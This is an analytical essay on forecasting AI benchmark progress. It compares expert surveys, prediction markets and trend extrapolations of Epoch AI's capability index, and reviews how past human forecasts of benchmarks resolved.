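AI Digest asks respondents for a central forecast on each question, though they can skip any. In the 2025 edition they could add an 80% interval, but fewer than four in ten gave a valid one. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the aggregate as the median of the respondents' own medians, which limits the effect of careless answers. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average that the tasks' estimated limits allow, but an answer of 50 would have moved the median no more than an answer of 2.

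Respondents to the 2026 edition forecast the highest ECI score of the year. Submissions closed on 25 January, so the forecasts can't reflect later events that year. AI Digest appears not to have published an aggregate of these forecasts.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys its members every month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The institute also reports forecasts from the general public for comparison. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Because LEAP returns to the same panel, a change in its median forecast is more likely to mean that people changed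 their minds than it would in a survey that recruits new people each year.

A LEAP median can hide both each person's own doubt and disagreement between people. LEAP measures the first by asking for probabilities as well as a central forecast. The second can be hidden because a panel that agrees closely and one that is deeply split can have the same median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to reach 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

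Prediction markets collect forecasts through trading. On Manifold, traders use play money called mana to buy shares in possible answers, and a share pays out if its answer is right. The price therefore serves as a probability estimate, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by correcting it. Some traders are AI systems. In a comment on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, three agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 discussed which answers might be mispriced.

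Traders can keep revising a market's forecast after a survey has closed. In February 2026, prices in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median of about 64% for the year's best result and a 13% chance of 80% or more. By June, traders in the other market put that chance at 98.9%. Respondents to the January survey could not update their answers. However, the February prices were a poor guide to what traders would believe four months later.

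### Open forecasts of the 2026 record

In January, Cotra published a forecast that the top ECI score would be 169 at the end of 2026. She started from the record at the time, 154, and noted that the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her central forecast is therefore close to a trend extrapolation, and her judgement shows mainly in the separate probabilities she gave to extreme events.

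She did adjust one forecast derived from the index. An ECI of 169 seemed to correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, but she expected about 80% because progress should slow near the ceiling. The S-curve behind the index already flattens there, so she may have counted the same slowdown twice.

Her forecast of the METR time horizon does not fit the ECI forecast very well either. She expected the 50% time horizon to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours, about five times as long. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling, a 15-point rise would make it eight times as long, or about 39 hours. The conversion is rough, but Cotra wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the 24-hour forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

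Manifold gives a full probability distribution for the highest ECI score of 2026. The table shows its prices on two dates. They don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Highest ECI of 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 19 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 155–160 | 4% | 1.9% |
| 160–165 | 11% | 6% |
| 165–170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170–175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175–180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180–185 | 7% | 11% |
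| 185 or above | 7% | 8% |

In March, the ranges below 170 held 37.8% of the probability. Reaching the median takes another 12.1 of the 29 percentage points in the next range. If the probability is spread evenly across that range, the median is 170 + 5 × 12.1 ÷ 29, or 172.1. The same calculation for April gives 174.0.

Both medians are above the trend. A straight line through the 11 reasoning models that had set records by 25 March, using the values Epoch AI published in September, reaches 168.7 at the end of the year. No model released between the two dates set a new record, so the line is the same for both. The market median was 3.4 points above the line in March, equal to about three months of progress, and 5.3 points above it in April, equal to about four and a half months.

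The question's rules make the gap harder to explain. Records arrive in steps, and Manifold may exclude very expensive models, so the market's median should have been below the line.

Recent progress accounts for part of the difference. A line fitted to only the six record-setting models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro rises by 15.4 points a year and reaches 170.6, two points above the longer line. The frontier would have to rise by almost 19 points a year to get from GPT-5.4 Pro's score to the April median by the end of December. Traders may have expected progress to accelerate because of news about models not yet released. They also saw an earlier edition of the index, whose values may have differed by about a point.

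The market may also have been too small for its median to be reliable. It had 24 traders in March and 28 in April, so the two-point rise could reflect the views of a few people. The market gave a 1.8% chance to a record below 155, although GPT-5.4 Pro and even the cheaper GPT-5.4 had already passed that score. Traders seem to have neglected this error. Correcting such a small one earns a trader very little, especially when the payout is months away.

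Traders gave a probability of 7–8% to a score of 185, which would require a rise of 26 points in ten months, more than twice the trend rate. That probability may be too high, but traders allowed for the kind of trend break that Epoch AI's interval leaves out.

These forecasts remain open until 31 December. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in early September. From there, the top score had to rise at about 9 points a year to reach Cotra's forecast of 169, and at about 25 points a year to reach the April market median. Two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have already raised the top score part of the way.

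### What people forecast beyond 2026

Neither LEAP nor the forecasting platform Metaculus appears to have a question about the ECI for any year from 2027 to 2030. The closest question on Metaculus was about the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 31 August 2026 and had 109 forecasters. About 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive, even though that question would be much harder to resolve.

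LEAP asks its members to forecast METR time horizons several years ahead. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best result at 80% success was 1.5 hours, they forecast the longest time horizon at that success rate by the end of 2026 and the year in which a model would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the medians. The doubling times in the table are calculated from these medians, assuming that a model reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

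| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time to then | Year of eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

The three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were within half an hour of each other, but their forecasts of when AI would reach eight hours were nine years apart.

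All three were also below METR's recent trend. METR estimates that 50% time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate, it would reach 5.8 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in March 2027. The experts may have foreseen limits that the trend does not reflect. But their two median forecasts are consistent only if progress slows abruptly around the turn of the year, and it seems more likely that many of them answered the two questions separately. A survey could check this by showing respondents the growth rate their answers imply and letting them revise.

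### Who answers

AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents for its 2025 edition mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were people who follow AI closely and chose to take part. Of the 73% who said they had professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

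This self-selection affects the aggregate because respondents who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. If AI Digest had recruited more people who expected them later, its medians would probably have been lower on the same evidence. Epoch AI points out that the two expectations don't have to go together. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of it.

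LEAP avoids some of this by choosing its panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites 2015 research by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. That skill may carry over to AI benchmarks, but the research did not test whether it does.

### Anchors and round numbers

Forecasters often start from the latest figure and adjust it, so if that figure is out of date, the error carries over into the forecast. AI Digest's question about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Cotra forecast about $17 billion for the end of 2025 and later concluded that she had simply multiplied the baseline by a growth factor. A friend told her that revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. With that baseline, her method would have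 given about $24 billion, much closer to the outcome she reports, $30.5 billion.

An outdated baseline causes less error in ECI forecasts because forecasters add points to the baseline instead of multiplying it. Cotra's starting value of 154 left out GPT-5.2 Pro, and including it would have raised her forecast by only about a point.

Forecasters can also stay too close to a correct baseline. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute post, the set had 15 problems at the time and the leading models had each solved one. The median forecast amounted to solving one more, and GPT-5.2 solved five soon after the survey closed. A dramatic new result can have the opposite effect. After OpenAI announced a large jump on FrontierMath in December 2024, AI Digest's respondents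 raised their median forecast from too low to slightly too high.

Some respondents probably give little thought to the exact figure. Epoch AI suspects that many people answered a question about public concern over AI with 1% or 2% because these were convenient round numbers. On the ECI, rounding a forecast to the nearest multiple of five can move it by up to 2.5 points, or about two months of progress. Manifold's five-point ranges have a similar effect on every forecast.

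The wording of a report can distort the forecasts it describes. LEAP once asked which of several scenarios for AI progress would best match reality, and its organisers reported the answers as the probabilities that the scenarios would happen. But a scenario can be the best match available and still be wrong in most of its details. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed to correct the report after a reader of its *Introducing LEAP* objected. Answers to a question about an index value are much harder to misreport in this way.

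### How little money moves a market

Small trades can move prices in a small market. On one day in December 2025, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* had 26 traders and a total trading volume of 6,729 mana, and its price implied a 27% chance of a time horizon between 8 and 12 hours. After another 65 mana of trading that day, the implied chance was 25%. Manifold offers new users 1,000 mana to start trading, so a single newcomer could have moved the price much further.

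A small market can still be accurate, and an obvious error should attract traders who want to profit from it. But correcting errors takes time and attention, and play money is a weak incentive. In a market with a few dozen traders, a move of two percentage points is too small to treat as evidence of a change in AI.

### What pooling can and can't remove

Combining forecasts helps because different people make different mistakes. If n people make errors with the same standard deviation, s, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has this standard deviation:

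s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If individual forecasts of the ECI have a standard deviation of 5 points and their errors are independent, the average of 25 forecasts has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average falls only to 3.6 points with 25 people and 3.5 with 421. A median behaves similarly but is less affected by extreme answers.

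Pooling forecasts corrects well for careless answers and individual preferences for round numbers. It does little to correct for an outdated baseline that everyone saw, or a survey that attracted mostly one kind of person. Adding people who use different evidence would help more than adding hundreds of similar people.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities themselves, using a record of how often past forecasts came true. A common version, Platt scaling, converts a probability p into a new one:

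new p = σ(a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b)

Here σ is the same S-curve as in the ECI's formula. If a forecaster has been too cautious, a is greater than 1, which moves probabilities away from 50%. For example, with a at 1.3 and b at 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 86%. If the forecaster has been overconfident, a is below 1, which moves probabilities towards 50%. The b term corrects a tendency to say yes or no too often.

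The evidence for recalibrating and combining forecasts comes mostly from AI forecasting systems. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research on forecasting bots, reports that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In another study it cites, by Phan and colleagues, the score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The synthesis also reports that 86% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. Human crowds may have different biases, so their forecasts would need a correction fitted to their own record.

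Few such records exist for the ECI. A yearly question about the highest score produces only one result each time, and estimating a and b requires many results. Forecasters could borrow the correction from questions about single benchmarks, but people who are too cautious about FrontierMath may be overconfident about an index. More frequent questions would provide data sooner, but only about forecasts a few months ahead.

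## How trend error grows with the forecast horizon

How fast a trend forecast's error grows depends on why the trend line is wrong. If progress is steady and models merely scatter around the line, the typical error at three years is about twice the error at three months. If the rate of progress changes on the day of the forecast, the three-year error is twelve times the three-month error.

### Steady, wandering and broken trends

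Suppose first that the frontier really does follow a straight line and each leading model lands a little above or below it. The forecaster's slope will also be slightly wrong, because it comes from only a few models. Together these give a typical error of:

error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (h + m)² ÷ S)

Here s is the scatter around the line, n is the number of models, h is the forecast horizon counted from the last model's release, and m is the time from the models' average release date to the last one. S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average. For the 13 leading reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, s is 1.16 points, m is 0.76 years and S is 3.39 years squared. This makes the slope uncertain by about 0.63 points a year, which adds little to the forecast error at three months but accounts for most of it at three years.

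Now suppose that surprises last. In a random walk with drift, the frontier gains a fixed amount a year on average, but a model that comes out two points too low lowers every later forecast by two points as well. Independent surprises partly cancel, so the error grows with the square root of time:

error = σ × √h

If every surprise between those 13 models was permanent, σ is about 4.6 points. That is probably too high, because the surprises have tended to reverse. In 9 of the 11 pairs of consecutive gains, one gain was above average and the other below, while a pure random walk would give five or six such pairs. The ECI frontier has therefore behaved more like scatter around a straight line than a random walk, although 12 steps is a small sample.

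If a trend break changes the rate by Δ points a year, the forecast error is Δ multiplied by the time since the break. For the slowdown considered earlier, from 14.2 points a year to 6.4, the error grows by 7.8 points a year.

Nobody knows when the next break will come, so a forecaster also has to allow for its date. If breaks of this size, upward or downward, arrive at random with an average of λ a year, the typical error they cause is:

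error = Δ × √(λ × h³ ÷ 3)

The error grows faster than the forecast horizon because a longer forecast is more likely to include a break and leaves more time for the break's effect to build up. The last column of the table assumes one break every three years. The ECI has had one clear break since 2023, which weakly supports that rate.

| Time ahead | Steady line with scatter | Random walk | Break on the first day | Breaks at random |
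|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 2.1 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 7.4 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 13.5 |

The risk of a break in the trend adds almost nothing to the ordinary scatter at three months, but by three years the error from that risk is five times as large as the error of a steady line. The errors in the random-walk column are calculated as if the forecaster knew the average rate of growth. Estimating that rate from 21 months of data would raise the three-year error from 8 points to about 13.

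Epoch AI's own prediction interval follows the first pattern. It is 8.0 points wide on 9 June 2026, when the last of the 13 models came out, and 10.1 points wide on 1 January 2027.

### A line drawn before reasoning models

Two backtests show how much the starting date matters. In the first, a forecaster in June 2024 draws a line through the five models that had led the index since March 2023: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The line rises by 2.3 points a year. It predicts 129.8 after six months, when o1 scored 142.7, and 133.2 after two years, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

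The textbook 90% interval does not account for a trend break. For Claude Fable 5, it would have run from 125.8 to 140.6, and the result was 22 points above its upper bound.

A trend break is only part of the explanation, because this line was unusually flat to begin with. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. A very strong first model followed by a year without a new record lowers the slope. The next table shows how the misses, in points, change when the forecaster chooses slightly different models.

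| Models in the line | Rise per year | Miss for o1 | Miss for GPT-5 | Miss for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 12.9 | 18.7 | 29.3 |
| The same, plus LLaMA-65B | 9.3 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| The same, without GPT-4 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.9 |

Meta released LLaMA-65B 18 days before GPT-4, and it scored 109.7. Including it in the fit halves the two-year error, and dropping GPT-4 cuts the error by two-thirds. Neither choice would have been obviously right or wrong in June 2024. All three trend lines were too low for all three models, so the direction of the error is much better established than its size.

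The choice of models probably also explains why Ho and colleagues found a smaller error when they extended a trend from September 2024. Their main series starts in 2023 and could include models older than GPT-4. When they allowed the trend to bend once, the part before the bend rose by 0.352 of their capability units a year, or about 8 ECI points, far above the flattest line's 2.3 points a year. They also looked only one year ahead.

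When Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with data going back to 2019, the forecast fell further short. The longer series rises by 0.42 units a year overall, compared with 0.55 in the main series, because it includes years when progress was slower.

### A line drawn after them

The second backtest starts in August 2025 and fits a line only to the six reasoning models that had led the index by then, from o1-mini to GPT-5. The line rises by 14.0 points a year. The table compares it with the next seven leaders.

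| Model | Days after GPT-5 | Line | Score | Score minus line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 152.6 | 150.3 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 154.2 | 153.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 126 | 155.1 | 155.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 182 | 157.3 | 156.2 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 210 | 158.4 | 158.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 259 | 160.2 | 161.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 306 | 162.0 | 162.5 | +0.4 |

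The largest error was the first, at a horizon of two months, and the RMSE across all seven is 1.2 points. GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months after GPT-5, scored 166 according to Lee, and the trend line gives 165.4 for its release date.

The forecast for Claude Fable 5 missed by 0.4 points, partly by luck, because the slope happened to be almost exactly right. With only six models to fit, the slope had a 90% range of 10.8 to 17.3 points a year, and the typical error to expect was 2.2 points.

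Both backtests use the revised scores from September 2026. As a partial check on the second, the trend line predicts 162.8 for Claude Fable 5 when it uses Epoch AI's December 2025 values, instead of 162.0, so later revisions did little to improve the result. Revisions matter even less in the first backtest, where the errors are many times larger than a typical revision.

The line's starting point mattered more. A line fitted to all 11 leaders since GPT-4 would have risen by 12.3 points a year. After two months, it would have been within 0.1 points of GPT-5 Pro's score, much closer than the reasoning-only line. But it would have been 4.0 points too low for Claude Fable 5, for which the reasoning-only line was more accurate.

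### Errors at each forecast horizon

Testing forecasts from a single starting date can mislead, so it is better to test them from successively later dates. In an expanding-window test, the forecaster fits a line to the first few models' scores, forecasts the scores of all later models, then adds the next model to the fit and repeats.

The September data allow eight such starting dates, from the release of o3-pro in June 2025 to that of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, which give 36 forecasts of later leaders. The table shows the RMSE in points by forecast horizon for a line through the reasoning models alone and a line through all leaders since GPT-4.

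| Days ahead | Forecasts | Reasoning models only | All leaders since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 91 | 12 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 92–182 | 13 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 183–274 | 8 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 275–365 | 3 | 0.6 | 4.9 |

The errors of the reasoning-only line barely change with the forecast horizon, as expected from a steady trend with scatter. The errors of the other line more than double within a year, and all 36 of its forecasts were too low. At three months, the two lines differ by less than a point, so a forecaster would need many results to tell which was better. The 36 forecasts overlap heavily, and only three of them extend more than nine months ahead, so the 0.6 in the last row means little.

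### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran a larger version of this test in April 2026, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, to find which kind of curve forecasts best. The test used four capability measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The simplest of the eight curves is one straight line for the whole period. Two others allow the slope to change. The "reasoning split" fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows a sudden jump as well as a new slope, and a piecewise line bends at one date if the data justify it. The remaining five speed up smoothly: a line with a small logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

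Epoch AI fitted each curve to data up to a cutoff, then measured its RMSE on the next model and on all models within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI and ranged from January 2024 to January 2025 for the other measures. Epoch AI decided in advance to use the six-month result as its main criterion, to balance looking far enough ahead with having enough data.

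Frequent releases can look like fast progress, so Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding each record until the next and the other by drawing a line between consecutive records. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

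The reasoning split forecast best on three of the four measures. It showed a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily series, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several curves met this threshold on each measure, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape.

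A six-month test can't settle whether a trend is straight or curved, because curvature has little effect over so short a period. A line that rises by 14 points a year and a curve that starts at the same rate but adds h² points after h years differ by 0.25 points after six months, well within the usual scatter, and by 9 points after three years. Epoch AI shows the errors at each horizon in an interactive chart, but its text ranks the curves without giving the sizes of their errors.

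None of the eight curves levels off. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) argues that a curve that does level off deserves consideration, and fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons. It also models reasoning as a separate component added to the underlying language models. The paper used all the available data for the fit, mainly to estimate when growth would start to slow, so it has not tested the S-curve on later models. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the two can give similar forecasts for the next few months but very different ones for the next few years.

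### The measure that did not speed up

WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line forecast its index best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not recently trained models for those conditions. It also warns that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

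*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which converts results on the same benchmark into task lengths, suggests that the time horizon jumped once but did not grow faster afterward. It rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, doubling about every five and a half months. It then more than tripled in three months, to 6.2 hours for o1-preview. From there it doubled about every six and a half months, reaching 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The uncertainty ranges are wide, particularly for the early models, so the growth rates before and after the jump may well be the same.

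*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that people choose and build benchmarks in response to what models can do, so the ECI and METR's time horizons may show the same 2024 acceleration because they share a measurement flaw. The WeirdML result gives this objection some support, since the acceleration is missing from a test that developers have paid less attention to. But a forecaster of the ECI still has to predict the index, flaws included. If training for popular kinds of benchmark produced part of the 14-point rate, the forecast will hold for as long as developers keep training that way.

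### April or September 2024

Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025 dated the start of the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Its later work dates it to September 2024, when those models appeared.

The earlier analysis fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a bend. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points per year before the bend and 15.5 after it. A standard comparison that penalises extra parameters favoured the bent line over a single straight line by a factor of about 13, and a stricter comparison favoured it by a factor of about 6.

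A bent line, whose two segments have to meet, can't represent a sudden jump. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines cross about 220 days earlier, in February 2024. A bent line therefore has to turn upwards early to reach the level of the reasoning models, even if nothing changed until September 2024.

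One misdated model also contributed. The December edition listed Gemini 1.5 Pro as a May 2024 release with a score of 132.3. The September edition splits it into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Moving the higher score to September makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record-holder in June and shifts the best date for the bend from 8 April to about 13 May.

Epoch AI's estimate of when the speed-up began is imprecise, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI set the September date by deciding which models count as reasoning models, not by estimating it. That date has a known cause, so it is the more natural starting point for a forecast.

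The two versions give similar forecasts over short periods. For the end of 2026, the bent line gives 171.6 and the reasoning line 169.9. For October 2028, they give about 199 and 195. The gap widens mainly because the bent line is steeper.

METR's series changes at around the same time, though *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) described the change only as a possibility. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, tested for it by comparing a bent line with a straight one a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data. The bent line clearly fitted better. According to the post, the ECI series is too short for the same test because its oldest leading model is GPT-4.

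### How soon a break can be noticed

A jump is much easier to notice than a change of slope. When o1-mini came out, it scored 7.4 points above the flattest of the June 2024 lines and nearly 4 points above the top of that line's 90% interval. A forecaster could see immediately that something was wrong, but could not tell from one model whether progress would also be faster from then on.

The new rate took about half a year to become clear. When o1 was released in December 2024, a line through the first two models rose by 23 points a year. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 lowered the estimate to 14.5 points a year, and it stayed between 14 and 16 as the next three leading models were released. Extrapolating from the first two models would have given a forecast of 157 for GPT-5, seven points too high.

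In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. They gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and estimated its capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

Noise had the largest effect on how long it took to detect an acceleration. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration, which ranged from twofold to eightfold, made little difference.

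Detecting changes quickly also produces false alarms. Their rate averaged 38% but ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. On the actual data, Ho and colleagues found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just short of the doubling they required, so their method would not have flagged a break that other analyses support.

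When an alarm may be false, it is better to adjust the forecast rate partway. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an alarm leaves a 40% chance that the rate has doubled, here from 14 to 28 points a year. For a forecast one year ahead, keeping the old rate gives an expected RMSE of 8.9 points, and switching to the doubled rate gives 10.8. Raising the rate by 40%, to 19.6 points a year, gives 6.9. At three months, all three errors are a quarter as large, so the choice makes little difference.

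A forecaster who sees only released models also learns late of a break in the trend. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 is clearest in unreleased models. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. If those models are as strong as the data suggest, the public frontier should start to rise above the 14-point line as they or their successors are released. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, the frontier would be further from the line after three months than any of the 13 leaders has been so far.

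## How human forecasts of AI benchmarks have resolved

Few human forecasts of AI benchmarks have resolved, and all those from large surveys and tournaments concern individual benchmarks rather than the ECI. Forecasts made about a year ahead have been too high for some benchmarks and too low for others. In the one large tournament with forecasts made two to three years ahead, they were too low for all four AI results that its organisers report.

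### The survey for 2025

In an AI Digest survey, 421 respondents forecast the best results AI systems would achieve by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), so respondents were forecasting eleven to thirteen months ahead. Each benchmark question drew between 345 and 380 answers. The table shows the median forecasts and the outcomes that Epoch AI reports.

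| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores are not percentages. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a solution by human experts.

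All five median forecasts were much closer to the actual results than a forecast of no change would have been. Even on Cybench, where the forecasts were least accurate, the median forecast was a rise of 27 points and the actual rise was 47.

Percentage points are a poor measure of how large a miss was, because scores follow an S-curve. The SWE-bench median was 7 points too high and the OSWorld median nearly 13 points too low, but both implied odds of success that were off by a factor of about 1.75. If the four benchmarks with percentage scores all had a slope of 0.10, the medians would have missed by an average of 5.4 ECI points. The errors partly cancel, so the average of the four forecasts would have been only 2.7 points too low, or about ten weeks of progress. Real slopes differ, so this is only an illustration, but the same crowd might well forecast an index better than the individual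 benchmarks in it.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the outcome, from a low of 70% on Cybench to a high of 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is very good calibration, but the intervals concern only five outcomes, so one more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the overall figure noticeably.

Respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. The outdated baseline explains part of the error, but many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold from the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion.

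Cotra came third in the survey. In her own review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had submitted them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3.

### What o3 did to the forecasts

The o3 announcement came about three weeks after the survey opened and raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The overall median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined forecasts from before and after the news that were wrong in opposite directions. AI Digest notes that o3 had already beaten the median of the earlier forecasts, so that median was below 24% and at least 16 points too low. The median of the later forecasts was about 10% too high, according to Epoch AI. The later forecasts had a much smaller error, even though their horizon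 was only a few weeks shorter.

OpenAI's reported score of 71.7% for o3 may have made forecasts on SWE-bench Verified worse, because some respondents used it as their starting point. AI Digest did not count the score because its rules allowed only one attempt, and it understood the score to be the best of five. The best score that counted rose from 55% to 62% that December. Some respondents also forecast scores near 90%, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb.

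Respondents' forecast for Cybench was too low. The survey gave 35% as the best score, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the 27-point gain they expected to the correct baseline, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error.

The outcomes also have problems. The RE-Bench question covered seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of them, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the year-end score comes from a substantially different test. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the median forecast's error. On FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the 24% starting score, while Epoch AI measured the outcome. Epoch AI's testing gave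 o3 at most 18.7%.

These problems make it hard to rank the five forecasts, but the crowd still correctly expected large gains on every benchmark.

### An earlier contest with larger misses

Some one-year forecasts have been less accurate. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

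On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1%, and the outcome was 67.5%. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks, slightly too low for video recognition and slightly too high for image recognition under deliberate attack.

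On the day the MATH question closed, Google published results for its Minerva model that raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of far too low.

A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared new forecasts from several groups with the June 2023 results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had entered his own forecasts in July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasts closed a month after his. The MATH result fell within their range for that benchmark, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

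These forecasts were for the same benchmarks at nearly the same horizon, so the difference must come from the forecasters or the platforms. A participant suggested in a comment that Hypermind's traders were less informed, and recalled that in the previous round the platform's interface had limited how wide a distribution could be.

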